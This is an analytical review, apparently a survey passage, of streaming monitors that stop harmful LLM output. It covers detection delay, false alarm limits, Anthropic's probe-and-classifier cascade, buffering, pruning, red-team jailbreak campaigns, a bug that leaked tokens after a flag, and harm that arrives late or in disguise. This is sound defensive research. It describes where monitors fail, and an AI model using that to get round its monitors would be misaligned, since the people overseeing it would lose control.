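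The monitor caught half of the harmful responses within their first 10 per cent, which is therefore about what one would expect from a detector that detects harm only after it appears. Ten per cent of an average response is about 42 words, or two sentences, so some of these stops may have been slow.

The prompt may also explain some of the early stops, because the monitor reads it along with the response. A filter that recognized every harmful prompt in FineHarm and ignored the responses would have a macro F1 of about 78. The monitor scores much higher, but much of the information it uses from the response could be in the opening words, where a model usually either refuses or agrees to help.

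An average stopping position can also favour a detector that stops too early. Suppose two harmful responses have 100 tokens each, and the harm begins at token 10 in the first and token 60 in the second. A detector that stops them at tokens 12 and 62 has an average stopping position of 37 per cent. Another detector stops both at token 5, before either becomes harmful, and looks much better by this measure because its average is 5 per cent.

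In one of FineHarm's examples, the harmful content also starts late. The user asks the model to sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to break into someone's email and suggest a breakfast, and the model does all four in order. Stopping 18 per cent of the way through would interrupt the poem, before the harmful content begins.

Li and colleagues calculated their accuracy measures only for whole responses, but they could have measured timing directly because FineHarm marks the harmful words. The delay for each response would be the position of the stop minus the position of the first harmful word, and it would be negative if the stop was premature.

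### Measuring from a marked onset

In about 86 per cent of 813 ordinary answers, Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first alarm in the sentence that annotators had marked as the start of the harmful content. Qwen also tested 569 responses that included the model's reasoning. It had discarded responses on which the annotators disagreed.

In the remaining ordinary answers, the alarm came earlier, later or not at all. This test gives much better evidence of timing than an average stopping position, because an alarm in the wrong place counts as an error. But an alarm on the last word of the sentence counts the same as one on the first, so the user may have read the whole sentence by the time the alarm comes. Discarding the disputed responses probably made the test easier, since an onset that people find hard to locate is likely to be hard for a detector too.

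The detector did worse on reasoning, which Qwen attributes to the reasoning's informal and unstructured style. It caught unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8 per cent of the 569 responses. Qwen calls these the "first 128 tokens", which could mean the first 128 tokens of the response, but the accompanying chart measures latency, so they are more likely the 128 tokens after the unsafe content begins.

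If that reading is right, the drop from 86 to 66.8 per cent understates how much harder reasoning is to monitor, because the second criterion is far more lenient. A sentence in a harmful FineHarm response averages about 20 words, so 128 tokens would cover roughly five sentences. A model writing 20 tokens a second produces them in a little over six seconds. The delay matters less if the service hides the reasoning from the user and can still stop the final answer.

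Neither result comes with a false alarm rate, so it is unclear how many harmless answers the same settings would interrupt. The rate matters because a stricter limit on false alarms greatly reduces the number of well-timed alarms. When Zibakhsh and colleagues ran the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same 813 responses, its first alarm fell inside the marked passage in 77.1 per cent of them with a 5 per cent false alarm limit, but in only 43.3 per cent with a 1 per cent limit. Only the threshold changed between those two figures. Qwen doesn't give the size of the model behind the 86 per cent, so part of the drop from 86 to 77.1 per cent could come from using a smaller model.

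The 86 per cent figure also seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' test on 300 human-marked responses, in which Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop too early. Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of the onset. Fang and colleagues place it at the first explicitly harmful token, which in the burglary answer would be "force". An alarm at the comma after "Still" would be one token early by their definition but correct by Qwen's, because the comma belongs to the harmful sentence.

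This difference can explain alarms that come a few words early, but probably not the whole result. A sentence is only about 5 per cent of a typical harmful response in FineHarm, and Fang and colleagues report that, for both detectors, many more stops than human markings fell near the beginning of the text. They ran the detectors with default settings, so a stricter threshold might have removed many of the premature stops, but the detectors would also have missed more harmful answers.

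Their plot gives each stop as a fraction of the response's length, so it doesn't show how many tokens early or late the stop was. An alarm that comes 5 per cent too early could be 5 tokens early in a 100-token response or 50 tokens early in a 1,000-token one. They also chose responses in which the harmful passages were easy to find, and the timing of alarms may differ when harm emerges gradually.

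### Three detectors with the same false alarm limit

Zibakhsh and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving three detectors the same false alarm limit and running them on Qwen's 813 unsafe responses. The table shows timing as well as detection rates. "Well timed" means that the first alarm fell inside the marked passage, and the last column gives the share of safe BeaverTails responses that each detector flagged.

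| False alarm limit | Detector | Caught | Well timed | Median delay (tokens) | Safe BeaverTails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 77.1% | 7 | 8.6% |
| 5% | SingProbe | 71.8% | 61.5% | 7 | 4.8% |
| 5% | ToRA | 83.6% | 75.6% | 5 | 8.3% |
| 1% | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 61.0% | 43.3% | 17 | 1.9% |
| 1% | SingProbe | 48.5% | 37.0% | 12 | 1.3% |
| 1% | ToRA | 59.5% | 50.2% | 8.3 | 1.8% |

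At the 1 per cent limit, the best detector depends on whether timing counts. Qwen3Guard-Stream caught slightly more unsafe responses than ToRA, but ToRA raised well-timed alarms in 50.2 per cent of them, compared with 43.3 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

The table also shows that Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first alarm outside the marked passage in 7.6 per cent of the responses with the 5 per cent limit, and in 17.7 per cent with the 1 per cent limit. A stricter threshold never moves an alarm earlier, so it can't add premature stops. With the 1 per cent limit, therefore, at least 10 per cent of the responses (more than 80 of the 813) had their first alarm only after the marked passage had ended.

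The median delays cover only the responses that a detector caught. At the 1 per cent limit, SingProbe has a median delay of 12 tokens, but it caught fewer than half of the 813 responses, so its median over all of them would be infinite. The share of well-timed alarms is a better single measure because it counts a missed response as a failure.

It is also unclear how a premature stop affects the median. Counting it as a negative delay would make a detector look faster the more often it stopped too early. Counting it as zero would have the same effect, but weaker.

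Some of ToRA's speed advantage may come from its stopping rule, as Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge. ToRA raises an alarm at the first token to reach the threshold, while Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two unsafe tokens in a row, which delays its alarm by at least one token. At the 5 per cent limit, this delay accounts for half of the two-token gap. At the 1 per cent limit, the gap is almost nine tokens, and the rule could explain most of it only if Qwen3Guard-Stream's scores often rose above the threshold for a single token and then fell back. Running both detectors with the same rule, each with a newly calibrated threshold, would show how much of the gap comes from the rule.

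The choice of annotators also affects the ranking. On SingStreamBench, SingProbe ranked whole responses best, with an R-AUC of 98.6 per cent against 94.5 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 92.8 for ToRA. But as Zibakhsh and colleagues point out, the same language model annotated both that benchmark and SingProbe's training data. ToRA has a similar link to the 813 responses through its Qwen teacher. Each detector does best on a test made by people or models connected to its training.

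The 5 per cent false alarm limit was also looser in practice for ToRA, which wrongly flagged 8.3 per cent of the safe BeaverTails responses, compared with 4.8 per cent for SingProbe. Lowering SingProbe's threshold to match ToRA's false alarm rate on this dataset would have let it catch more unsafe responses. ToRA's lead of almost 12 percentage points in detection is therefore probably too high an estimate for traffic that resembles BeaverTails. The calibration responses came from the same datasets as ToRA's training examples, which may have given it an advantage.

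### What the user has already read

Delay in tokens is a rough measure of harm because some tokens matter much more than others. An answer may still be listing equipment fifty tokens after the onset, while a single sentence may give the one temperature the user needed. A better measure would be how much useful harmful information the user received before the stop.

Many evaluations don't measure how early a detector stops a harmful response. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, counted an attack on Claude as blocked if the alarm went off at any point in the response. Two detectors could therefore have the same attack success rate even if one stopped the answers at the first dangerous step and the other at the last.

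In *Kelp*, a less obvious example, Alibaba's researchers compared how often Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to WildGuard prompts when protected by Kelp, by SafeDecoding, which changes how the model picks its tokens, or by Model Surgery, which edits the model's weights. They also measured general helpfulness with MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Safeguard | Harmful answers | MT-Bench |
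|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 7.74 |
| Model Surgery | 16.1% | 7.56 |
| SafeDecoding | 14.4% | 7.61 |
| Kelp, using the last token | 3.1% | 7.69 |
| Kelp, using any token | 2.0% | 7.66 |

Kelp reduced harmful answers far more than the other two methods and had little effect on helpfulness. But whenever Kelp flagged an answer, the researchers replaced all of it with a refusal. In a service that shows text as the model writes it, the user would already have read everything before the alarm. The 2.0 per cent is therefore the share of answers whose harm Kelp missed completely, and the share of users who would see some harmful text is higher. The figure would be accurate for a service that withheld each answer until it was complete, which wouldn't need a streaming detector.

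A software error at Anthropic suggests how much a short delay can matter. Sharma and colleagues invited outside testers to attack a version of Claude that had a streaming classifier on its output. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards.

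About 183 active participants submitted 113 reports of possible jailbreaks. One report at first seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a field. The researchers then found that an error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. They concluded that the error was in the system around the classifier, and that none of the reports had truly succeeded on all ten questions.

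The case suggests that a delay of around a hundred tokens can determine whether an attack works, even when the classifier recognizes the harm. Qwen allowed the same delay in its test on reasoning. However, Sharma and colleagues don't say how much of the useful detail came after the flag, so some may have appeared before it. Their system was also unusually sensitive, refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A detector with an acceptable false alarm rate would probably flag the same answers later.

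Their grading method could also measure how much information leaks before a stop. For each question, they had a model without safeguards write several answers, then listed the key facts these answers usually contained. A language model checked how many of those facts appeared in the answer a tester had obtained. Running the same check on only the text before the alarm would show what share of the answer's listed facts the user had already seen. If an answer contained 12 listed facts and three appeared before the alarm, the leak would be 25 per cent, regardless of how many tokens those facts took up.

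This measure would have its own errors. Sharma and colleagues found that testers could score higher by getting long, rambling answers that happened to mention many of the listed facts, and they believe many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. The list also weights its facts equally, although a procedure may depend on just one of them. Still, unlike a simple count of blocked attacks, the measure would distinguish a detector that stops an answer in its introduction from one that stops it near the end.

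### Testing on the model's own answers

Most of the timing tests use recorded text that the monitored model didn't write, such as the responses in FineHarm. For an external guard, this matters only if the recorded text differs in content or style from the text the guard will check in use. For an intrinsic monitor, using text the model didn't write also affects the hidden states that the monitor reads.

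A recorded answer shows where a detector would have stopped it. When a model rereads its own answer after the same prompt, it computes the same hidden states as when it wrote the answer, apart from small rounding differences. Stopping an answer also doesn't change the tokens before the stop. In a related check, Zibakhsh and colleagues scored fixed texts both with a fast offline method and token by token, as in live use, and only about 0.2 per cent of ToRA's token verdicts changed.

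The problem arises when the model reads an answer it would not have written. For example, a model with strong safety training would refuse to explain how to commit a burglary, but a test feeds it another model's answer, which begins "Sure, first find". As the model reads these words, its hidden states may still favour a refusal or may reflect how unlikely the text is, and a probe could learn to use this mismatch as a sign of harm. In live use, a jailbroken model generates every word itself, so the mismatch may be weaker or absent, and the probe could react later or not at all.

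Harmful answers also differ between models. An uncensored model may give instructions at once, while a safety-trained model that has been tricked may first add warnings or a fictional setting. The harmful content would then start later in the answer, and a detector tested only on answers from uncensored models could have much longer delays or more premature stops on answers from tricked models.

Alibaba's researchers built StreamGuardBench for *Kelp* to avoid this mismatch. They had ten open models, five text-only and five that also accept images, answer prompts from four safety datasets. Each detector is then tested on responses from the model it monitors. The researchers switched off random sampling so that other groups can reproduce the responses.

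The benchmark includes both Response F1, which uses only the last token, and Streaming F1, which counts a response as flagged if the detector flags any token. The next table shows some results from *Kelp* for Qwen3-8B's answers to WildGuard prompts. DSA (Disentangled Safety Adapters) is another detector that reads the model's hidden states, but its developers did not design it for streaming.

| Detector | Response F1 | Streaming F1 |
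|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.711 | 0.410 |
| RoBERTa | 0.796 | 0.766 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.481 | 0.560 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.434 | 0.635 |
| DSA, reading every layer | 0.690 | 0.458 |
| Kelp | 0.846 | 0.833 |

The small text classifiers T5 and RoBERTa differ by less than 9 points on complete answers, but the gap grows to more than 35 points when any token can raise the alarm, probably because T5 raises many more false alarms on unfinished text. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma instead improve when any token can raise the alarm. They probably miss many harmful answers when they judge only the complete text, so the additional checks help them more than the extra false alarms hurt. Choosing a detector by Response F1 alone would favor T5 over ShieldGemma, although ShieldGemma does much better in streaming use.

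Streaming F1 still does not measure delay, because an alarm at the first token counts the same as one at the last. StreamGuardBench has only one label per response, which is not enough to determine whether an alarm was premature or how long after the onset of harmful content it came.

The benchmark provides evidence that the source of the training text matters. Alibaba's researchers trained Kelp on prompts and answers from one model to monitor another. Training a detector for Qwen3-8B on answers from the closely related Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as training it on Qwen3-8B's own. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B gave notably worse results, with the largest losses in Streaming F1. The researchers suggest this is because the two model families tokenize text differently and have different refusal styles, which changes how signs of risk develop over an answer. Training on a mix of answers from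 several other models recovered much of the loss.

Wei and colleagues' results for ADTGuard also fit this pattern, since it did better than Qwen3Guard on Qwen3-8B's own answers but worse on responses from other sources. Both sets of results concern accuracy, so they don't show how a detector's delay in tokens changes when it moves from recorded text to the model's own answers.

The same uncertainty applies to the ToRA comparison. Zibakhsh and colleagues note that they replayed existing responses and that ToRA would receive the same sequence of tokens in live use. That is true for any given text, but Qwen3-0.6B might never have generated these responses itself. ToRA and SingProbe both use Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states, while Qwen3Guard-Stream computes its own, so live responses could change the detectors' ranking as well as their delays.

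Even StreamGuardBench differs from a live service. It records only one answer per prompt, although with random sampling the same prompt can lead to both harmless and harmful answers. Its prompts are also fixed, while a real attacker whose answer is cut off can rephrase the request and try again. To measure delays more realistically, researchers could sample several answers to each prompt from the monitored model and have people mark where the harm begins in each harmful one. They would have to repeat the marking for each new model, which is probably why timing tests so often reuse old text.

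## Running a monitor in a live service

A live service has to run the detector alongside the model, decide when to show each piece of text, and act when the detector flags something. A mistake in any of these steps can let harmful text through even if the detector is accurate. Cunningham and colleagues warn that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, much like the error that let Anthropic's earlier testers receive 128 more tokens after a flag.

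### One response from prompt to stop

Suppose a service runs an intrinsic monitor on the burglary answer, "Burglary is a crime. Still, force the back window open." The model first processes the whole request in one pass, then writes the answer token by token. At each step, the serving software passes the hidden states of the chosen layers to the monitor.

The score for each token arrives one step after the model picks it. In the phrase "the back window", the model picks "back" using the hidden state of "the", and computes the hidden state of "back" only when it processes that word to pick "window". To check every token before showing it, the service must delay its output by at least one token, or 50 milliseconds at 20 tokens a second.

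Suppose this service always holds back the three newest tokens. If a token scores 0.50 or more, a second classifier checks the text so far, and the service stops the answer if that classifier flags the text as harmful. The word "crime" scores 0.55, but the second classifier doesn't flag "Burglary is a crime", so the answer continues. It also continues after "the", which scores 0.60, because the text is still too vague for the second classifier to flag. After "back", which scores 0.75, the second classifier flags the text. The service discards "force the back", and the user sees only "Burglary is a crime. Still,".

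Holding back three tokens is just enough here, because generation stops two tokens after the first harmful one. In general, if the detection delay is d tokens and the service holds back b tokens, the user sees d + 1 − b harmful tokens, or none if the result is zero or less.

### A probe backed by a second classifier

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has two stages. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, the service escalates the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final logit combines both scores:

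z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Suppose the service stops an answer when z is above 0. A chemistry student's harmless question gets a logit of 2 from the probe and −5 from the classifier, so z is −1.15 and the answer continues. A disguised request for weapons information gets 4 from the probe and −1 from the classifier, so z is 1.75 and the service stops the answer, although the classifier alone would have let it through.

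The classifier receives an exchange only if it crosses the probe's threshold, so it can't correct the probe's misses. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch nearly all attacks. A low threshold is practical because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user's request.

Cunningham and colleagues arrived at this design in steps, starting with separate classifiers for the prompt and the response. They then tried a single exchange classifier, which judged the response together with the prompt and resisted disguised attacks better. Next, they tried a cascade of two exchange classifiers, in which a small one screened everything and a larger one checked what the small one flagged. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with the probe. The table shows how much compute each system used relative to the first, and the share of real traffic it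 refused.

| System | Relative cost | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the cascade without a probe, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounted for 77 per cent of that total. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5 per cent of traffic, so the total falls to 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

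The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Escalating only 5.5 per cent of traffic accounts for an 18-fold reduction. The rest comes from a newer second-stage model and a more efficient serving pipeline, which would have reduced compute even without a probe.

The computation figures in the table are relative to the first system, not to running Claude. Sharma and colleagues reported that their original classifiers added about 23 per cent to the computation of running Claude. If the first system added as much, the final one would add about 0.8 per cent.

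### A month of real traffic and 1,736 hours of attacks

Anthropic ran the final system as a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of the traffic. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 to a second stage and the system would refuse about 500, so the second stage clears around 99 per cent of what it receives.

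Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system. The improvement over their own recent systems is less clear, because two of the systems in their table refused slightly less. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, so the false positive rate could be well below 0.05 per cent. Users never saw the refusals, so the test couldn't show how people would respond to being cut off.

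To test how well the system resisted attacks, Anthropic paid outside testers to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers to all eight questions.

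One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate of the four systems, but one event is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Testers had found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the cascade without a probe. If vulnerabilities occurred at random at that rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none almost half the time. The results therefore suggest that the probe made the system much cheaper to run without noticeably weakening it, but they don't establish that the probe improved security.

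The failure to find a universal jailbreak also does not mean that none exists. The paid testers found none for the cascade without a probe either, but experts outside the programme later found one using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Which exchanges to escalate

Developers differ in which conversations they send to the second stage. Anthropic trained its first stage to recognize attempts to obtain harmful information. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage is a topic filter that detects, for example, whether a conversation concerns biology. Making a request look innocent is less likely to get it past a topic filter, but the filter also sends ordinary biology questions to the second stage, which needs more compute.

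*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the uncertain cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8 per cent of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, so the cascade costs about 8 per cent as much as sending everything to the model.

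Accepting very high probe scores without a second check saves computation, but it leaves confident false alarms uncorrected. Anthropic's system does check such scores with a classifier, though the check may have little effect. If the probe gives a logit of 10, the classifier's logit has to be below −12.2 to bring the combined score under 0.

### Why the probe and the classifier make different mistakes

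Combining two classifiers helps most when they make mistakes on different exchanges. If both scores contain random errors of the same size, and the errors have correlation ρ, averaging the scores multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. With a correlation of 0.3, the average keeps 65 per cent of the variance, but with a correlation of 0.9 it keeps 95 per cent, so the second classifier adds almost nothing.

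In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers did with each other. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. Text classifiers use the words of the exchange, so they are likely to misclassify the same passages. The probe uses the hidden states of the model that is writing. If that model calls a reagent a "food flavoring" at the user's request, it still has to represent the real substance to give working instructions, so its hidden states may reveal that substance.

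A text classifier can offset some of the probe's weaknesses. The probe only adds up evidence, so it may give a high score to a passage full of chemical terms, whatever the passage's purpose. This could explain why it raises more false alarms on harmless science. A full language model can better judge how the terms relate to each other. This explanation is plausible, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't confirm it by examining individual cases where the probe and classifier disagreed.

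The gain in detection from combining the probe with the classifier is stronger evidence that the probe is useful than their low correlation, because random numbers would also correlate poorly with the classifier. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which may exaggerate the gain a little, but equal weights worked almost as well.

### Delay between tokens

In *SingProbe Technical Report*, Ant Group's researchers measured how much their monitor slows the model down. They built it into SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, so the same process generates and scores each token. They then sent 8,192-token requests to Ling-3.0-flash, had it write 1,024-token replies, and compared the timing with and without the monitor over eight rounds.

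The monitor increased the time between tokens by 0.18 per cent with one request at a time and by 0.45 per cent with 32 at once. At 20 tokens a second, the larger figure would add about a quarter of a second to a 1,024-token answer that takes 51 seconds. Running the monitor on the prompt as well lengthened the wait for the first token by about 1 to 2 per cent.

Ant Group's researchers conclude that the relative overhead doesn't grow with the number of simultaneous requests. But their averages rise slightly, and a large service may process more than 32 requests at once on the same hardware. Even if the overhead doubled, it would stay below 1 per cent.

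Li and Xue compared their probe with guards that run as separate models. The probe added about 0.1 milliseconds of delay after the model finished writing, compared with 40 to 54 milliseconds for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and 450 to 600 milliseconds for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which judges only the complete response. The probe needed 8 megabytes of memory, while each guard needed 14 to 16 gigabytes.

The 0.1 milliseconds can't be the probe's total running time. Li and Xue report that a single call takes up to 0.6 milliseconds, so checking every second token of a 1,000-token answer could take up to 300 milliseconds. The user would hardly notice this delay because it is spread over the whole answer, but it makes Ant Group's measurement between tokens a better guide to how much time an intrinsic monitor adds.

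### Weaker results on the model's own answers

A fast monitor is useful only if it stays accurate on what the model writes. SingProbe had a higher F1 score than Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B on answers to safety prompts written by the larger of two Ling models, but not on those written by the smaller one. These scores measure agreement with the majority vote of three other detectors. The table shows them beside SingProbe's scores on existing labeled answers from the same collections (HarmBench, WildGuard and XSTest).

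| Base model | SingProbe, existing answers | SingProbe, new answers | Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3.0-tiny | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Ling-3.0-flash | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Much of the drop occurs because harmful answers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones. If half of 10,000 answers are harmful, it catches 4,500, raises 50 false alarms and has an F1 of 0.94. If only 200 are harmful, it catches 180, raises 98 false alarms and has an F1 of 0.75, even though it recognizes each kind as well as before. The F1 of Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B also fell sharply, from 0.84 on existing answers.

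SingProbe did much worse on the smaller model, and rarity doesn't explain why. Its two versions were 3 points apart on existing answers but 17 points apart on new ones, while Qwen3Guard's score barely changed between the models. On Ling-3.0-tiny's answers, SingProbe agreed with the majority 81 per cent of the time, compared with 87 to 88 per cent for the other detectors. A smaller model's hidden states may represent harm less clearly, and the difference may show up only when the model writes its own text.

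The labels may also put SingProbe at a disadvantage because they came from three models that read only text. If SingProbe recognized harm that all three missed, the test counted it as a false alarm. Human labels for a few hundred of the disputed answers would show how often this happened. Until then, an operator running a small model has reason to test an external guard before relying on an intrinsic monitor.

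### Holding back a sentence

An external guard takes longer than a probe to classify text, so a service that uses one has to delay the text by more than a token or two. In SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues designed around such a delay, a buffer holds tokens until a sentence is complete. The guard, a four-billion-parameter model, then checks the answer so far while the writing model continues with the next sentence. The service shows the completed sentence only if the guard classifies the answer as safe.

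This arrangement adds little delay because most checks finish before the model has written the next sentence. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying recorded answers, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks of about ten. Each check took 36 milliseconds. At 160 tokens a second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a chunk, so only the final check delays the answer. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes 31 milliseconds, so the checks gradually fall behind.

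| Method | Added delay, up to 160 tokens a second | Added delay, 320 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| One check after the complete answer | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Pausing the model for every check | 576 ms | 576 ms |
| Checking while the model continues | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

These figures measure only how much later the answer finishes. The buffer also delays its start. At 20 tokens a second, the first token would normally appear after about 50 milliseconds of generation. With the buffer, a ten-token opening sentence appears after 536 milliseconds, and a 30-token one after about a second and a half. Both waits are much shorter than the eight seconds needed to generate a complete 160-token answer. After the first sentence, text arrives a sentence at a time.

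Delays could be longer in a busy service, because the replay was run as if the guard were always available and every check took 36 milliseconds. Sentence boundaries also work poorly for code or tables, where the next full stop may be hundreds of tokens away. The service would need to split such text another way, such as by line breaks or a maximum chunk length.

The buffer hides all harmful text only if the guard recognizes the first harmful sentence as soon as that sentence ends. If the guard needs one more sentence, the reader has already received the first. On average across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5 per cent of unsafe responses within two sentences, but Yu and colleagues counted those sentences from the start of the response. A response whose first sentence was harmful could therefore count as caught within two sentences even if the reader had already received the first.

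SentGuard also interrupted 7.41 per cent of safe responses on average, and 15.2 per cent on Safe-RLHF. Safety benchmarks contain more sensitive material than ordinary traffic, so the rate in a live service would probably be lower, but it would have to be far lower to approach Anthropic's 0.05 per cent.

Stopping early also saves some computation. SentGuard stopped unsafe responses after 5 to 27 per cent of their tokens, depending on the benchmark, and saved between 64 and 451 tokens per response. This saving hardly matters in ordinary traffic. If a service stopped one answer in 2,000 and saved 451 tokens each time, it would save an average of about a quarter of a token per answer, which is far less computation than the guard uses.

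### Deciding before the text leaves

A buffer works only if the service finishes checking each chunk before releasing it. If the service sends the chunk first, the reader receives the words that triggered the alarm. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) studies how to guarantee that the check comes first for filters that search for fixed text patterns.

Each rule in Frost's filter has two patterns, and an answer violates the rule once both have appeared anywhere in it. The filter adds each new chunk to the text it has already read, checks the rules, and releases the chunk to the reader only if the answer so far violates none of them.

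The difficulty is that a match at the end of a chunk can disappear when more text arrives. Suppose a rule looks for the separate words "color" and "shape", and the text arrives in four chunks:

| New chunk | Text so far | "color" found | "shape" found | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | "color" | for now | no | release |
| "s " | "colors " | no | no | release |
| "color " | "colors color " | yes | no | release |
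| "shape" | "colors color shape" | yes | for now | withhold |

After the first chunk, "color" looks like a complete word, but the second chunk turns it into "colors". A filter that permanently recorded the first match would be wrong. Frost's method keeps confirmed matches separate from those that hold only if the text ends there. The filter checks only the text received so far, so it still blocks the last chunk, even though the next letter could have turned "shape" into "shapes".

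The simplest correct filter rescans the entire answer after every chunk. Frost proves that the new method makes the same decision at every chunk without rescanning, however the service divides the text. About 202,000 test cases, run in two programming languages, produced no mismatches.

The method's speed advantage depends on chunk size. For a 16,384-character answer split into 64-character chunks, rescanning processed about 2.1 million characters in total and took 97 milliseconds, while the new method took 30. With 512-character chunks, rescanning processed only about 270,000 characters and took 12 milliseconds, less than half as long as the new method.

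Frost's guarantee covers only the listed patterns, so a paraphrase or a misspelling gets through. The filter also can't retract the part of a violation that it released before the final chunk. Frost founded the company whose product uses the filter, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results yet.

Services that use learned detectors can follow the same order, but they don't get the same guarantee. A pattern is complete at an exact character, whereas a learned detector's score may rise only several tokens after the harmful text begins, so the service may have already sent some of that text before it withholds the chunk that raises the alarm. With a strict limit on false alarms, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream had a median delay of 17 tokens, so a service would have to hold back 18 tokens to hide the harmful text in half of the responses that the detector catches. At 20 tokens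 a second, every reader would wait almost a second longer for the first word.

### Cutting off, escalating or choosing another continuation

Cutting the answer off is the simplest response to an alarm and needs no further computation. It also does the most harm when the alarm is false, because the user loses the rest of a harmless answer. A service that cut off every exchange flagged by Anthropic's probe would interrupt 5.5 per cent of its traffic. Immediate cut-offs therefore require a much stricter threshold for raising an alarm, so the monitor misses more attacks.

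Escalation allows a more sensitive threshold, but the service has to decide what to do with new text while the second classifier runs. Harmful material may get through if the service keeps releasing text, while holding it back makes the answer pause for the user. This pause would affect only escalated exchanges, whereas a permanent buffer delays every answer. Cunningham and colleagues report how much computation their second stage saves, but not how long users would wait for its result.

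A service could also try to change the answer instead of ending it. Li and Xue describe a prototype that edits the writing model's hidden states after an alarm. For a linear probe with weights w, the edit is

h′ = h − β · w / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and β sets the strength. This moves the hidden state in the direction that the probe associates with safe text. Early trials suggested that the model then wrote a safer continuation instead of an abrupt refusal, but Li and Xue haven't measured how often. The probe itself can't measure it, because the edit lowers the probe's logit by β · ‖w‖ whether or not the text improves. A separate guard or human readers would have to judge the results.

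In pruning, the model writes several possible continuations, called branches, and the service drops those with the highest harm scores, without changing the model's hidden states. Ant Group's researchers simulated this with 16 pairs, each containing a query and a safe opening. They chose pairs for which three to five of eight initial continuations were unsafe. For each pair, Ling-3.0-flash wrote 24 different branches of 64 tokens. SingProbe scored the end of each branch, and the model then completed each branch eight times. A separate guard judged the 3,072 completed answers.

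| Share of branches dropped | Unsafe share, dropping at random | Unsafe share, dropping the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Dropping half of the branches worked almost as well as it could have. Without filtering, 76 per cent of the answers were unsafe, so even if every discarded branch had led only to unsafe answers, the unsafe share among the rest would have been (0.76 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.52. SingProbe came within about a percentage point of that limit, so nearly all the branches it removed must have been unsafe. It was less precise at finding the safest branches. Among the tenth it ranked safest, 22 per cent of the answers were still unsafe, whereas a perfect ranking would have brought the share close to zero.

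The random figure of 0.76 is surprisingly high, since at most five of the eight initial continuations were unsafe for any pair. One possible reason is that the 24 branches had to differ from each other. If the model's refusals often began with the same words, removing duplicates would have removed mostly safe branches.

Pruning also takes more computation than the other actions, because keeping one branch in ten means generating ten times as much text at that point. A service could limit the extra computation by pruning only escalated answers. With Anthropic's escalation rate of 5.5 per cent, generating ten 64-token branches instead of one would add about 32 tokens per answer on average. The user would still have to wait for the branches. The experiment counted a flat refusal as safe and didn't check whether the surviving answers were useful, so the extra computation might produce only a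 refusal.

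## Harmful content that arrives late or in disguise

A monitor can work well on answers that are harmful from the first sentence and still fail on one that turns harmful only after several pages. If the monitor averages over the answer, the long harmless opening may outweigh the harmful passage. The training data may have contained too little late harm for the detector to learn to recognize it. The detector's memory may also reach a "safe" state during the opening and then change too slowly. Other answers are harmful throughout, but disguise the harm or split it into parts that look harmless.

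### Averages over the whole answer

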